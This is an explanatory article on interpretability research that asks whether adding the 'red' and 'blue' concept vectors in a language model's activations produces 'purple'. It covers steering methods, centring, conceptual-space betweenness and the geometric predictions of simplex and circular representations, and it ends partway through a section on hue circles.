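# Whether vectors for related concepts combine in language model activations: red, blue and purple

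## Concept vectors, steering and why colour is a good test

Large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants, turn text into long lists of numbers and turn those lists back into text. A concept vector is a list of numbers that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as the colour red, inside a network. Steering means adding a concept vector to the model's numbers part-way through this process, which can push the output towards a chosen subject, tone or behaviour. Most research on steering deals with one concept at a time. Much less is known about adding the vectors for two related concepts. Adding red and blue might produce text about purple, text that mentions both colours, text that mentions only one of them, or nonsense.

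### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it holds a list of numbers, which the model's layers revise in turn. The list at one layer and one position is called an activation. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) report that activations in the language part of Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one of three image-reading models they studied, have 3,584 entries. An activation with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, and ordinary vector arithmetic applies to it, so two activations can be added entry by entry.

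Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer changes activations by addition. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the update as

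h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the activation once that layer's attention block has made its addition. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales activations along the way.) The running total is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the starting vector for the token plus everything that the blocks so far have added. After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

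This design gives individual entries of the residual stream no special role, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a concept can lie along a direction that spans thousands of entries. Researchers therefore look for a red direction rather than a single entry for red.

### Finding a vector for red

The simplest recipe uses averages. Collect activations from texts in which the concept is present, collect others from texts in which it is absent, and subtract:

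v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of finding and using concept vectors. It computed this difference of means from 144 short examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

For a family of concepts, such as a set of colours, a close relative of this recipe is handier. The average activation over many inputs that share a concept is its centroid, μ_c. Subtracting an overall average μ from each centroid gives

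v_c = μ_c − μ

This subtraction, called centring, removes what all the inputs have in common (for instance, that there is an object on a background) and keeps what distinguishes red from green. Savietto and colleagues made vectors for red, green, blue, yellow, orange and purple this way, from images of single coloured shapes, and scaled each vector to length 1.

The choice of what to subtract matters when adding concept vectors. Raw centroids share a large common part, and adding two of them counts that part twice. Centring over a small set can remove too much. If μ is the plain average of the centroids being compared, the centred vectors must sum to zero. With only red and blue in the set, the blue vector is exactly the red vector reversed, so their sum is zero whatever the model has learned. A sum of centred vectors can therefore be interpreted only relative to the set of concepts used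 to compute μ.

Averages also capture whatever else appears alongside the concept in the examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction found from a limited set of contrasting examples may include other factors that co-occur with the target. A "red" vector built from sentences about blood and fire engines will probably also partly represent danger.

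A linear probe finds a concept vector through classification. Researchers train weights w so that w·h, passed through a function that maps it to between 0 and 1, predicts whether the concept is present in activation h. They then use w as the concept vector. It points in the direction that best separates the training examples, which may differ from the direction in which activations move when a text becomes about red. Savietto and colleagues note that probes can rely on shortcuts in the training set. This weakness matters when the team steers with colour vectors.

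A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples at all. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the entries in z, so that only a few directions are active for any token. Each direction d_i is a candidate concept vector, or feature. People or another language model then label it by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Nobody decides in advance that there will be a feature for red. Barez and colleagues point out that features can duplicate each other, and that a general feature can fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed its direction.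 For example, a "red" feature might be active on "red" but not on "crimson". *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) cautions that features an autoencoder learned for reconstruction need not be causally useful for steering.

The term "concept vector" covers the products of all these methods here, which is also how Savietto and colleagues use it.

### Steering

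To steer, researchers stop the model's computation at a chosen layer, replace the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

and let the remaining layers run as usual. The number α sets the strength. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, the researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" at layer 37 of the 62 layers of Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, with a strength of 4, and then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) treats a correct answer to the second part as the less interesting result: if a "bread" direction enters at a late layer, it is no surprise that the token "bread" comes out. The same caution applies to colour. A late addition of "red" may do little more than raise the odds of the word "red".

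Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made responses follow the user's instruction less well, for every method whose strength they varied. At the earlier layers, the presence of the concept rose with strength and then fell. Adding two concept vectors at full strength usually gives a longer vector than using one, so the effects of steering too strongly could be mistaken for the two concepts failing to combine.

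Steering and the residual stream both work by pure addition, but the effects of steering vectors on the output don't necessarily add up. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note on transformers, explains why. Once a vector v is added at some layer, every later block receives a changed input and responds to it non-linearly, so the block's own contribution changes in ways that no simple function of v predicts. The sum of two vectors is exact at the layer where they are added, but only experiments can show their combined effect on later layers.

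### The linear representation hypothesis

The reason to expect concept vectors to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known precursor is a pattern in older word vectors, where king minus man plus woman gives a vector near queen. The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, including families of concepts that lie on a curve. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, against 11 in 2023. They criticise the weak version as nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be attributed to the features it does not cover. They propose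 tying each claim to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates the hypothesis into three claims: simple classifiers can read concepts off activations, moving activations along certain directions steers the output, and activations are additive mixtures of these directions. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the others.

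Reading off is the easiest to establish, but even here the result depends on how the researcher divides up the concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes that sorted the stones into black and white were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes that sorted them into the current player's and the opponent's reached 99 per cent. The model did represent the board, but by whose stones they were rather than by their colour. Similarly, a model may not divide colours the way the English words "red" and "blue" do.

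A method that detects a concept well won't necessarily steer well, as the benchmark by Wu and colleagues shows. They tested each method on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two versions of Google's Gemma-2. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall steering score is a type of average that is pulled down sharply by a low rating on any of the three.

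| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but steered less than half as well. When the team used labelled examples to pick better autoencoder features, detection rose sharply to 0.917 while steering fell slightly to 0.157. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the autoencoders' poor results, using the same style of rating to argue that they can outperform simple baselines. The gap between detecting a concept and steering with it does not depend on that dispute, since the probe shows it too. All the vectors steered far worse than a plain request in the prompt.

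The additive claim bears most directly on red plus blue. In symbols, it says that

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is the direction of a feature and each α its strength in the present text. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), takes this to be the heart of the matter and breaks it into two properties: features combine by addition, and a feature grows more intense as its vector gets longer. Twice the red vector should mean more red, not a different hue. A concept may take up several dimensions and still behave this way.

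The additive formula may be unreliable for several reasons. Models appear to encode more features than their activations have dimensions (superposition), in which case the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular and each interferes slightly with the others. Directions can also change between layers, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), so it may not make sense to add a red vector from one layer to a blue vector from another. More fundamentally, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) describes additivity as the property that vectors for primitive concepts yield composite concepts when added. This fits best when both concepts can apply to the same thing, as "red" and "square" can, but a surface that is red all over cannot also be blue. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the success of feature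 vectors remains incomplete until researchers understand how, or whether, networks combine them to represent more complicated relationships.

### Why colour

For most pairs of concepts, nobody can say what the sum of their vectors should represent. There is no agreed midpoint between honesty and politeness, for example. Colour is unusual because people have measured its structure independently of language models, by asking observers to match lights and to judge how different two samples look. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's arrangement of colours agrees with these measurements.

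Hue is the quality that makes a colour red, yellow, green or blue, regardless of how light or vivid it is. Hues form a closed loop that runs from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Purple connects the two ends of the rainbow.

RGB describes a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen emits, each usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Pure red is (255, 0, 0), pure blue (0, 0, 255) and yellow (255, 255, 0). Equal steps in these numbers can look very unequal to the eye. CIELAB, which the International Commission on Illumination adopted in 1976, has one axis for lightness, one running from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its designers chose the scales so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look.

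RGB represents colours as vectors, so their sums are known. Adding red and blue light gives (255, 0, 255), which is magenta. Averaging the numbers gives about (128, 0, 128), a darker colour called "purple" in web standards. Blue and yellow light add up to white, and the average of their numbers is grey. Paint behaves differently because pigments absorb light. Blue paint absorbs most red light and yellow paint absorbs most blue light, so a mixture reflects mainly green light. Red and blue paint make a purple, often a dull one.

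Mixing red and blue gives something close to purple in both light and paint, but mixing blue and yellow gives different results. CIELAB gives a third result for blue and yellow, because the midpoint of the straight line between screen blue and screen yellow is a greyish pink. For screen red and screen blue, the CIELAB midpoint is a deep magenta, somewhat redder than the purple of the web standards. "Between" therefore has no meaning for colours without a chosen space and a path through it, and nobody designed the space inside a language model. If "red" and "blue" are vectors of several thousand numbers in that space, what does their sum represent?

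## What "red plus blue" could mean

Researchers can combine a red vector and a blue vector in several ways, and the combination can have different effects on a model's text. An experiment needs exact definitions of the operation and the effect, because the same result can mean different things under different operations.

### Sum, average, interpolation and replacement

Write r for the red vector, b for the blue vector and h for the activation that the model holds at the chosen layer. Adding the sum gives

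h′ = h + α(r + b)

and adding the average gives

h′ = h + α(r + b)/2

The sum of the red and blue vectors is twice their average, so both point in the same direction and have the same cosine similarity to any other vector. Adding the average at strength 2α is the same edit as adding the sum at strength α.

Length matters again when the vector is added to an existing activation h. Suppose that h has length 100, that r and b each have length 20, and that all three are perpendicular. The sum r + b has a length of about 28, and adding it to h turns h by about 16 degrees. The average has a length of about 14 and turns h by about 8 degrees. Later layers therefore receive activations that point in different directions. If features combine by addition, the sum adds red and blue at full strength, while the average adds each at half strength.

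The angle between the two vectors affects the length too. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the sum has length √(2 + 2c):

| Cosine similarity of red and blue | Length of sum | Length of average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 1.89 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |

So an average might fail to produce purple only because the steering was too weak, and a sum only because it was too strong. Several recent papers deal with this by measuring strength relative to the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales each steering vector to a chosen fraction of the length of h, because one fixed coefficient would be negligible at some layers and overwhelming at others. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) does much the same, because activations get longer as models get larger. *How Far Can You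 Steer?* (2026) keeps the raw coefficient but reports the relative strength beside it. Fixing the relative length of red plus blue rules out overshooting as an explanation, but it weakens both colours. If r and b are perpendicular, each has about 71 per cent of the strength it would have alone.

The two vectors may also start with different lengths. The 500 concept vectors in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had a mean length of 4,664 ± 982. If two perpendicular vectors are 982 longer and 982 shorter than that mean, their sum lies 33 degrees from the longer one and 57 degrees from the shorter, so a "red" result could reflect a longer red vector. A vector's length depends partly on how well the examples behind it agree, since activation differences that point in different directions partly cancel when researchers average them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language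 Models* measures this agreement as the mean cosine similarity between each example's activation difference and the finished steering vector. Scaling r and b to the same length before adding them removes the imbalance.

Linear interpolation generalises the average:

m(t) = (1 − t)r + t·b

The mixture (1 − t)r + tb is red at t = 0, blue at t = 1, and the average of the two at t = ½. If r and b have equal lengths, the vectors in between are shorter, so adding the halfway vector changes the activation less unless researchers rescale it. Some steering methods don't move along a straight line. For example, Angular Steering, which *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used for comparison, rotates the activation within a fixed plane.

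Equal steps along the line between two vectors need not produce equal changes in behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* divided its concepts into those the model often detected when researchers injected them and those it mostly missed. The researchers then steered the model with points along the line from the missed group's average vector (t = 0) to the detected group's (t = 1). The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve and reached 50 per cent only at about t = 1.15, beyond the detected group's average. This experiment measured whether the model noticed an injection, not which concept it wrote about. If colour behaved similarly, though, the text might stay about red for most of the way to blue and then change quickly, and the midpoint would have no special status.

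Replacement is a different kind of edit, since it discards h:

h′ = m

Such edits are generally called activation patching, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as substituting some portion of a network's activity at an intermediate layer. For red and blue, the vector m could be the average of the two raw centroids, which is very different from their sum. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computed a centroid for each token type in GPT-2. The length of the average of these centroids grew from 35 to 379 across the layers, and at the last layer a typical centroid was only about 0.3 times that length away from the average. The sum of two such centroids would therefore be roughly twice as long as either, while their average would stay among the other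 centroids. Because each block rescales its input, doubling an activation would not change what the next block adds, but the addition would be half as large relative to the activation.

Replacement can have a stronger effect than addition. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) transferred a fact from one agent (the holder) to another (the receiver). Overwriting the receiver's activations with the holder's scored 0.742 at best, while adding a weighted mixture of three holders' activations scored 0.438. The paper concludes that adding only "tilts" the receiver's state. However, the comparison also varied the number of holders, with one used for replacement and three for addition.

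Replacing an activation with a centroid removes context. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped activations near the end of 14 language models by the token that came next. In 13 of the models, between 79 and 91 per cent of the variance lay within these groups, among different contexts for the same next token. A centroid averages out this variation. In a sentence about a painted door, adding a colour vector keeps whatever information the activation already holds about the door, while replacing the activation removes that information from that position.

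### Shared components and centring

The component that raw colour vectors share, which centring removes, can dominate their sum. Suppose that every colour vector has length 1 and that any two have a cosine similarity of 0.79, a value that researchers have measured for colours in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Suppose also that what remains of each vector, once the shared component is gone, is perpendicular to what remains of the others. Then

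r = √0.79·g + r′ and b = √0.79·g + b′

where g is the shared direction, with length 1, and r′ and b′ each have a squared length of 0.21. The squared length of the sum is

|r + b|² = 4 × 0.79 + 0.21 + 0.21 = 3.16 + 0.42 = 3.58

The shared component, g, accounts for 3.16 of the uncentred sum's squared length of 3.58, or about 88 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for a single colour vector. Its share rises because adding the two vectors doubles the length of the shared component but multiplies the length of the distinguishing component by only 1.41. If g stands for colour in general, the sum is mostly a vector for "colour". These figures are calculated from assumed numbers, not measured in a language model.

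Under the same assumptions, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.84 with green, while red alone has a similarity of 0.79. Adding blue to red would increase the similarity with green even though the sum contains nothing specific to green. Similarities between uncentred sums and other colours, including a similarity of 0.84 with purple, therefore cannot establish that red and blue make purple.

Activation vectors in language models often share a large component. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) models an activation as the sum of the behaviour of interest, noise and a bias vector that all activations share, and uses centring to remove the bias. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examined 169 vectors for demographic groups, such as combinations of education and income. At layer 17, the median cosine similarity between two of them was 0.90. Centring the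 vectors by subtracting their average raised their overall correlation with survey data from 0.185 to 0.301. But the correlation fell within each of the three kinds of group checked separately, for example from 0.490 to 0.454 for education and income.

Centring also constrains the similarities between the vectors. Abrahao proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after centring on their own average, their mean pairwise cosine similarity is −1/(K − 1). This gives −1 for two colours, −0.5 for three and −0.2 for six. A negative similarity between centred red and blue therefore doesn't show that the model represents them as opposites. With six colours, their similarity should be compared with −0.2.

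*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centring reduced the mean similarity between clusters of activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model, from 0.362 to 0.002, and took this as consistent with clusters spread evenly around the origin. But the identity implies that centring many clusters of similar length on their average gives a mean similarity near zero however they are arranged. Abrahao withdrew some of his earlier claims for this reason.

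### Five possible outcomes

Suppose researchers add red and blue vectors while a model continues "She painted the door". The sentences below are invented examples, not model output.

| Outcome | Example | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate concept | She painted the door purple. | Words for colours between red and blue become more likely than under either vector alone |
| Joint concept | She painted the door in red and blue stripes. | Both colours appear in the same text, on different parts or objects |
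| Alternation | She painted the door red. (In another sample: She painted the door blue.) | Each text has one colour, and the colour varies between samples |
| Retreat to the shared category | She painted the door a cheerful new colour. | Talk of colour increases, without favouring red, blue or purple |
| Incoherent text | She painted the red red blue the red red. | Repetition, broken grammar or gibberish |

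One sample is not enough to detect alternation, which means that the model's probabilities are split between "red" and "blue". The steered activation at the first new word is the same in every run from the same prompt, and samples vary because words are drawn at random according to these probabilities. Once the model has generated "red", that word becomes part of its input, which may keep the rest of the sample red. If the split is very uneven, nearly every sample will have the same colour. In the extreme case, the text always mentions red and never blue.

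A text can contain both colour words and still describe an intermediate concept, as "a shade between red and blue" does. Conversely, a text may mention purple because the model has learned from its training data that red and blue paint make purple. That result would reveal little about whether purple lies between red and blue in the model's activations.

Some common measurements would miss most of these differences. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* measures the effect of a "Paris" vector by comparing the probabilities of words for Paris with those of words for Tokyo. A similar comparison of red words with blue words could come out near zero whether adding the red and blue vectors produced purple, stripes, an even alternation between the two colors, or no effect.

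Incoherent text often means the steering is too strong. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steered a model between calm and stormy prose in 224 configurations, with vectors from 5 to 50 per cent of the typical activation length. Coherence fell at higher strengths, although strong steering in the middle layers was also the most effective. Moving from calm to stormy prose was easier than the reverse, so adding blue to a passage about red may give a different result from adding red to a passage about blue.

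### Betweenness and convex regions

The clearest account of an intermediate concept comes from the theory of conceptual spaces, which Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist at Lund University, developed to describe human concepts. It represents objects as points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as pitch, weight or hue, and distance in this space stands for dissimilarity. Gärdenfors and Williams, in *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, define betweenness from distance alone. A point y is between x and z if and only if

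d(x, y) + d(y, z) = d(x, z)

In other words, going through y adds nothing to the journey.

Which points lie between x and z depends on the measure of distance. *A Comprehensive Implementation of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) contrasts two measures. With straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the points between x and z form the line segment joining them. With Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each dimension, they fill a box. Under Manhattan distance, a red square lies between a red circle and a blue square, because a shortest path from one to the other can change the shape first and then the colour.

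Gärdenfors and Williams note that polar coordinates, with hue as an angle, suit human colour perception best. A simplified colour circle has six hues at equal steps: red at 0 degrees, orange at 60, yellow at 120, green at 180, blue at 240 and purple at 300. Red and blue are 120 degrees apart the short way round. Purple is between them because it is 60 degrees from each, and those distances add up to 120. Green is not between them, because it is 180 degrees from red and 60 from blue, which adds up to 240.

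A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. Gärdenfors proposes that natural properties correspond to convex regions, so if two shades are both red, any shade between them should be red too. "Red or blue" fails this test because purple lies between red and blue but is neither. *Formalising Concepts as Grounded Abstractions* (2021) gives such either–or concepts as examples of non-convex concepts. Alternation is also non-convex, because the set of samples contains red and blue but nothing in between.

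The theory also explains how purple can lie between red and blue and still be a colour in its own right, as many speakers treat it. Gärdenfors and Williams divide a space into categories by assigning each point to the nearest prototype, the most typical example of a category. If purple has a prototype at 300 degrees, its category runs from 270 to 330. Without that prototype, the point at 300 degrees would be on the border between the red and blue categories. The prototype therefore changes how the point is categorised, but not its position between red and blue.

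A language model can alternate between two words even when its underlying representation stays the same. English has no everyday single word for the hue halfway between yellow and green, so a model whose activation represented that hue precisely might still write "yellow" in some samples and "green" in others.

Convexity is a hypothesis about human concepts, and philosophers dispute it. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* (2016), argues that the requirement is theoretically problematic and fits poorly with other parts of the theory. He points out that evidence from colour may not carry over to other domains, and that dividing a space by nearest prototypes can yield non-convex regions when distance is not Euclidean. Gärdenfors, in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, accepts both points. He replies that he never presented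 convexity as guaranteed, and that a hypothesis that could not fail would have no empirical content. The account is therefore best supported for colour. However, the theory cannot establish whether points between red and blue in a model's activation space correspond to colours between red and blue in human perception.

### Harder pairs of colours

Red and yellow are the easiest pair. Orange lies between them on the hue circle, averaging their screen values also gives orange, and English has a common word for the result. The only complication is that "orange" also names a fruit, so a story about an orchard would not count as a mention of the color.

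Green lies between blue and yellow on the hue circle, but the straight line between them passes close to grey. Either green or grey could count as an intermediate concept, but they would suggest different arrangements inside the model, so researchers need to choose a colour space before they look at the output. A green output could also come from a memorised fact about mixing paint.

Red and green are opposite each other on the simplified circle, 180 degrees apart in both directions, so every hue meets the definition of betweenness. Yellow qualifies (120 + 60 = 180), and so does blue. On a circle based on screen colours, red and green are 120 degrees apart and yellow is the only midpoint. Red and green paint make brown when mixed, so text about brown would suggest that the model was drawing on knowledge of paint. The model might also write about Christmas, which is associated with both colours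 but isn't a colour between them. That text would count as a joint concept if it mentioned red and green things, and would otherwise fall outside the five outcomes.

Black and white differ in lightness, not hue, so grey lies on a straight line between them, with no second route around a hue circle. The sign for a joint concept is unreliable here, because "black and white" is also a fixed phrase for a kind of film or photograph. Hernández-Conde offers swans, which are either black or white, as a counterexample to convexity. Gärdenfors answers that colour is not part of what makes a bird a swan, and that people would accept a yellow one. A model that wrote about swans would be describing something that comes in both colours, not grey.

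Crimson and scarlet are both kinds of red. If red is a convex region, every shade between them is also red, so the word "red" in the output could mean either the intermediate shade or the shared category. To tell these apart, researchers would need a finer description of the colour, such as its RGB values.

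## What three geometries predict for the sum of red and blue

Whether the sum of the red and blue vectors represents purple depends on where a model places purple. Three of the arrangements researchers have proposed for related concepts give different answers. Each colour may have its own direction, the colours may lie on a flat circle, or they may lie on a curve that bends through many dimensions.

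### When the sum is closest to purple

Let r, b and p be vectors of length 1 for red, blue and purple. The cosine similarity between the sum and purple is

cos(r + b, p) = (r·p + b·p) / |r + b|

and the cosine similarity between the sum and red is

cos(r + b, r) = (1 + r·b) / |r + b|

Blue gives the same value as red. The denominators match, so the sum points closer to purple than to red or blue exactly when

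cos(p, r) + cos(p, b) > 1 + cos(r, b)

The average points in the same direction as the sum, so the rule also applies to it. This rule and the worked examples below are arithmetic on assumed vectors, not results from the cited papers or measurements of a language model.

If red and blue are perpendicular, for example, purple's similarities with them must add up to more than 1, so a similarity of 0.6 with each is enough but 0.4 is not. Geometrically, the rule holds when the triangle with corners at red, purple and blue has an angle greater than 90 degrees at purple.

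A component shared by all three vectors affects this comparison less than it affects a single similarity. It cancels in the differences p − r and p − b, and the angle at purple depends only on those differences. If the shared component makes up a fraction s of each vector's squared length, the gap between the two sides of the rule is multiplied by 1 − s and keeps its sign. When s is 0.79, the gap is about a fifth of what it would be after centring, so small measurement errors could reverse the result.

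Even if the sum passes the rule, pink or violet might be closer to it than purple is. The model's later layers also don't necessarily process the sum according to cosine similarity, since a small component in one direction can affect their output more than a large one in another.

### A separate direction for each colour

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of categories such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile. It concerns the end of the model, where the final activation is multiplied by the stored vector for each token. The account requires that adding a concept's vector make the concept more likely without changing unrelated concepts or the relative likelihood of its subtypes. For instance, adding the animal vector should make words for animals more likely without favouring mammals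 over birds. The mammal and bird vectors therefore each consist of the animal vector plus a part perpendicular to it. If colours work the same way, red, blue and purple share a "colour" component and differ in the rest.

The account also predicts that mutually exclusive categories form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. Park and colleagues prove this from the assumption that the model can produce any combination of probabilities for the categories. Such a model can make purple more likely without changing the ratio of red to blue. If the three vectors lay on one line, moving along it could not do this.

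In the most symmetrical simplex, all corners are equally far apart. Networks trained to classify inputs approach this arrangement at their last layer, a phenomenon called neural collapse. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes later work that found a similar structure for language models by treating next-token prediction as classification.

Suppose that a model arranges eleven colours this way: black, white, grey, red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink and brown. After centring, any two of them have a cosine similarity of −1/10, or −0.1. The sum of red and blue has a length of √1.8, about 1.34, so its similarities are

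with red or blue: (1 − 0.1) / 1.34 = 0.67

with purple: (−0.1 − 0.1) / 1.34 = −0.15

Green, brown and the other colours also come out at −0.15, so purple has no advantage over any of them. The sum contains equal parts red and blue and no intermediate colour, which suggests that it corresponds to text that mentions both colours or alternates between them. Using raw vectors doesn't change this. If every pair of colours has the same similarity c, the rule requires 2c to exceed 1 + c, which is impossible when c is below 1.

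However, the simplex alone does not determine whether the sum is closer to purple or to red and blue, because the proof by Park and colleagues does not require equal distances. Purple cannot lie on the straight line between red and blue, but it can be close to that line. If purple had a similarity of 0.5 with each of them, and the similarity between red and blue stayed at −0.1, the three would still form a triangle. The sum would then be closer to purple than to red or blue, because 0.5 + 0.5 is more than 1 − 0.1.

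The theory also describes an ideal case in which a concept's vector has the same dot product with the stored vector of every word that belongs to the concept, and a dot product of zero with every other word. A red vector would then raise the scores of "red" and "crimson" equally and leave the score of "purple" unchanged, unless purple counts as a kind of red. Adding red and blue would make "purple" less likely, because the scores of red and blue words would rise while its own stayed the same. Park and colleagues expect trained models to fit this ideal only approximately.

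They tested the theory on Google's Gemma-2B, using 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In one test, they estimated each concept's vector from 70 per cent of its words and checked it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. Sibling concepts also had similar vectors, as expected if they share a component from their parent concept. This similarity disappeared when they shuffled the stored vectors among the words.

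*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that much of this geometry would appear regardless of what the model had learned. Running the same code on five nonsense categories, each of roughly a hundred unrelated objects, again produced a simplex. Animal categories formed one even when random vectors replaced the trained token vectors.

The critics offer two explanations. The first is that random vectors in a space with as many dimensions as Gemma-2B's 2,048 are already nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity that is typically only about 0.02, positive or negative. The second is that Park and colleagues "whiten" the token vectors before measuring angles, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and this pushes the vectors closer to perpendicular. If the space had at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening could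 make all the words' vectors exactly perpendicular, and any made-up hierarchy would then fit the theory.

The critique also reported that joy came out perpendicular to sadness, although the two are opposites. Kiho Park, the first author of the original paper, replied that the plot contained no estimate of the joy vector. Park estimated the similarity between joy and sadness at 0.22. He also described new controls in which the parent vector was perpendicular to the difference between child and parent even with shuffled token vectors, because the child's words were still a subset of the parent's. When the team estimated the parent and child vectors from independently chosen samples of words, this relation no longer held for the shuffled vectors but still held for the real ones.

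These controls are good evidence that the model encodes the hierarchy, but weaker evidence for the simplex. On the simplex, Park replied that the paper's contribution was to give concept vectors a meaningful length, and that words should gather at the corners, although in practice they are somewhat spread out. The nonsense simplexes are still a reason to doubt that a simplex is a sign of learned structure.

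But the objection barely changes the prediction for red and blue. If the colour vectors were random and perpendicular, the sum would have a similarity of 0.71 with red and with blue, and 0 with purple. Without evidence of further structure, researchers should therefore expect the sum to resemble both red and blue rather than purple.

Whitening also complicates any test based on cosines, because it changes the angles between concepts. It leaves the model's output probabilities the same, since a matching change to the activations compensates for it. A sum could therefore satisfy the rule in one set of coordinates and fail it in another, with no change in the model's output. Without whitening, Park and colleagues no longer found the perpendicular relations they had predicted. Their method also works only at the last layer, whereas researchers usually steer at earlier ones.

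### A flat circle of hues

Some concepts may not divide into separate directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. A simplex of colours would be reducible because its colours would never be active together, while an evenly filled circle of hues would be irreducible.

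The team looked for irreducible features by grouping sparse autoencoder directions with high cosine similarity. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days of the week and months formed circles in the right order. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century were also arranged in a circle. GPT-2's three groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. The team found few other interpretable multi-dimensional features, and could not tell whether such features are rare or the method missed them.

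Now suppose that colours lie on a circle of this kind, at their hue angles on a computer screen: red at 0 degrees, yellow at 60, green at 120, cyan at 180, blue at 240 and magenta at 300. Red is then the vector (1, 0) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Their sum is (0.5, −0.87), which is the vector for magenta. Their average is (0.25, −0.43), which has the same hue but is half as far from the centre. The sum fits the rule, since magenta has a similarity of 0.5 with both red and blue, and 0.5 + 0.5 is more than 1 − 0.5.

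| Colours added | Angle between them | Hue of the sum | Length of sum | Length of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 60° | Orange | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| Red and blue | 120° | Magenta | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Red and green | 120° | Yellow | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Blue and yellow | 180° | None | 0 | 0 |
| Red and cyan | 180° | None | 0 | 0 |

If the vectors encoded only position on the hue circle, blue and yellow would cancel, as would red and cyan, and steering with either sum would have no effect. For pairs that are almost opposite, a small error in estimating one vector could change the predicted colour completely. Red plus a colour at 170 degrees gives a very short vector at 85 degrees, a yellowish green, while red plus a colour at 190 degrees gives an equally short one at 275 degrees, a violet.

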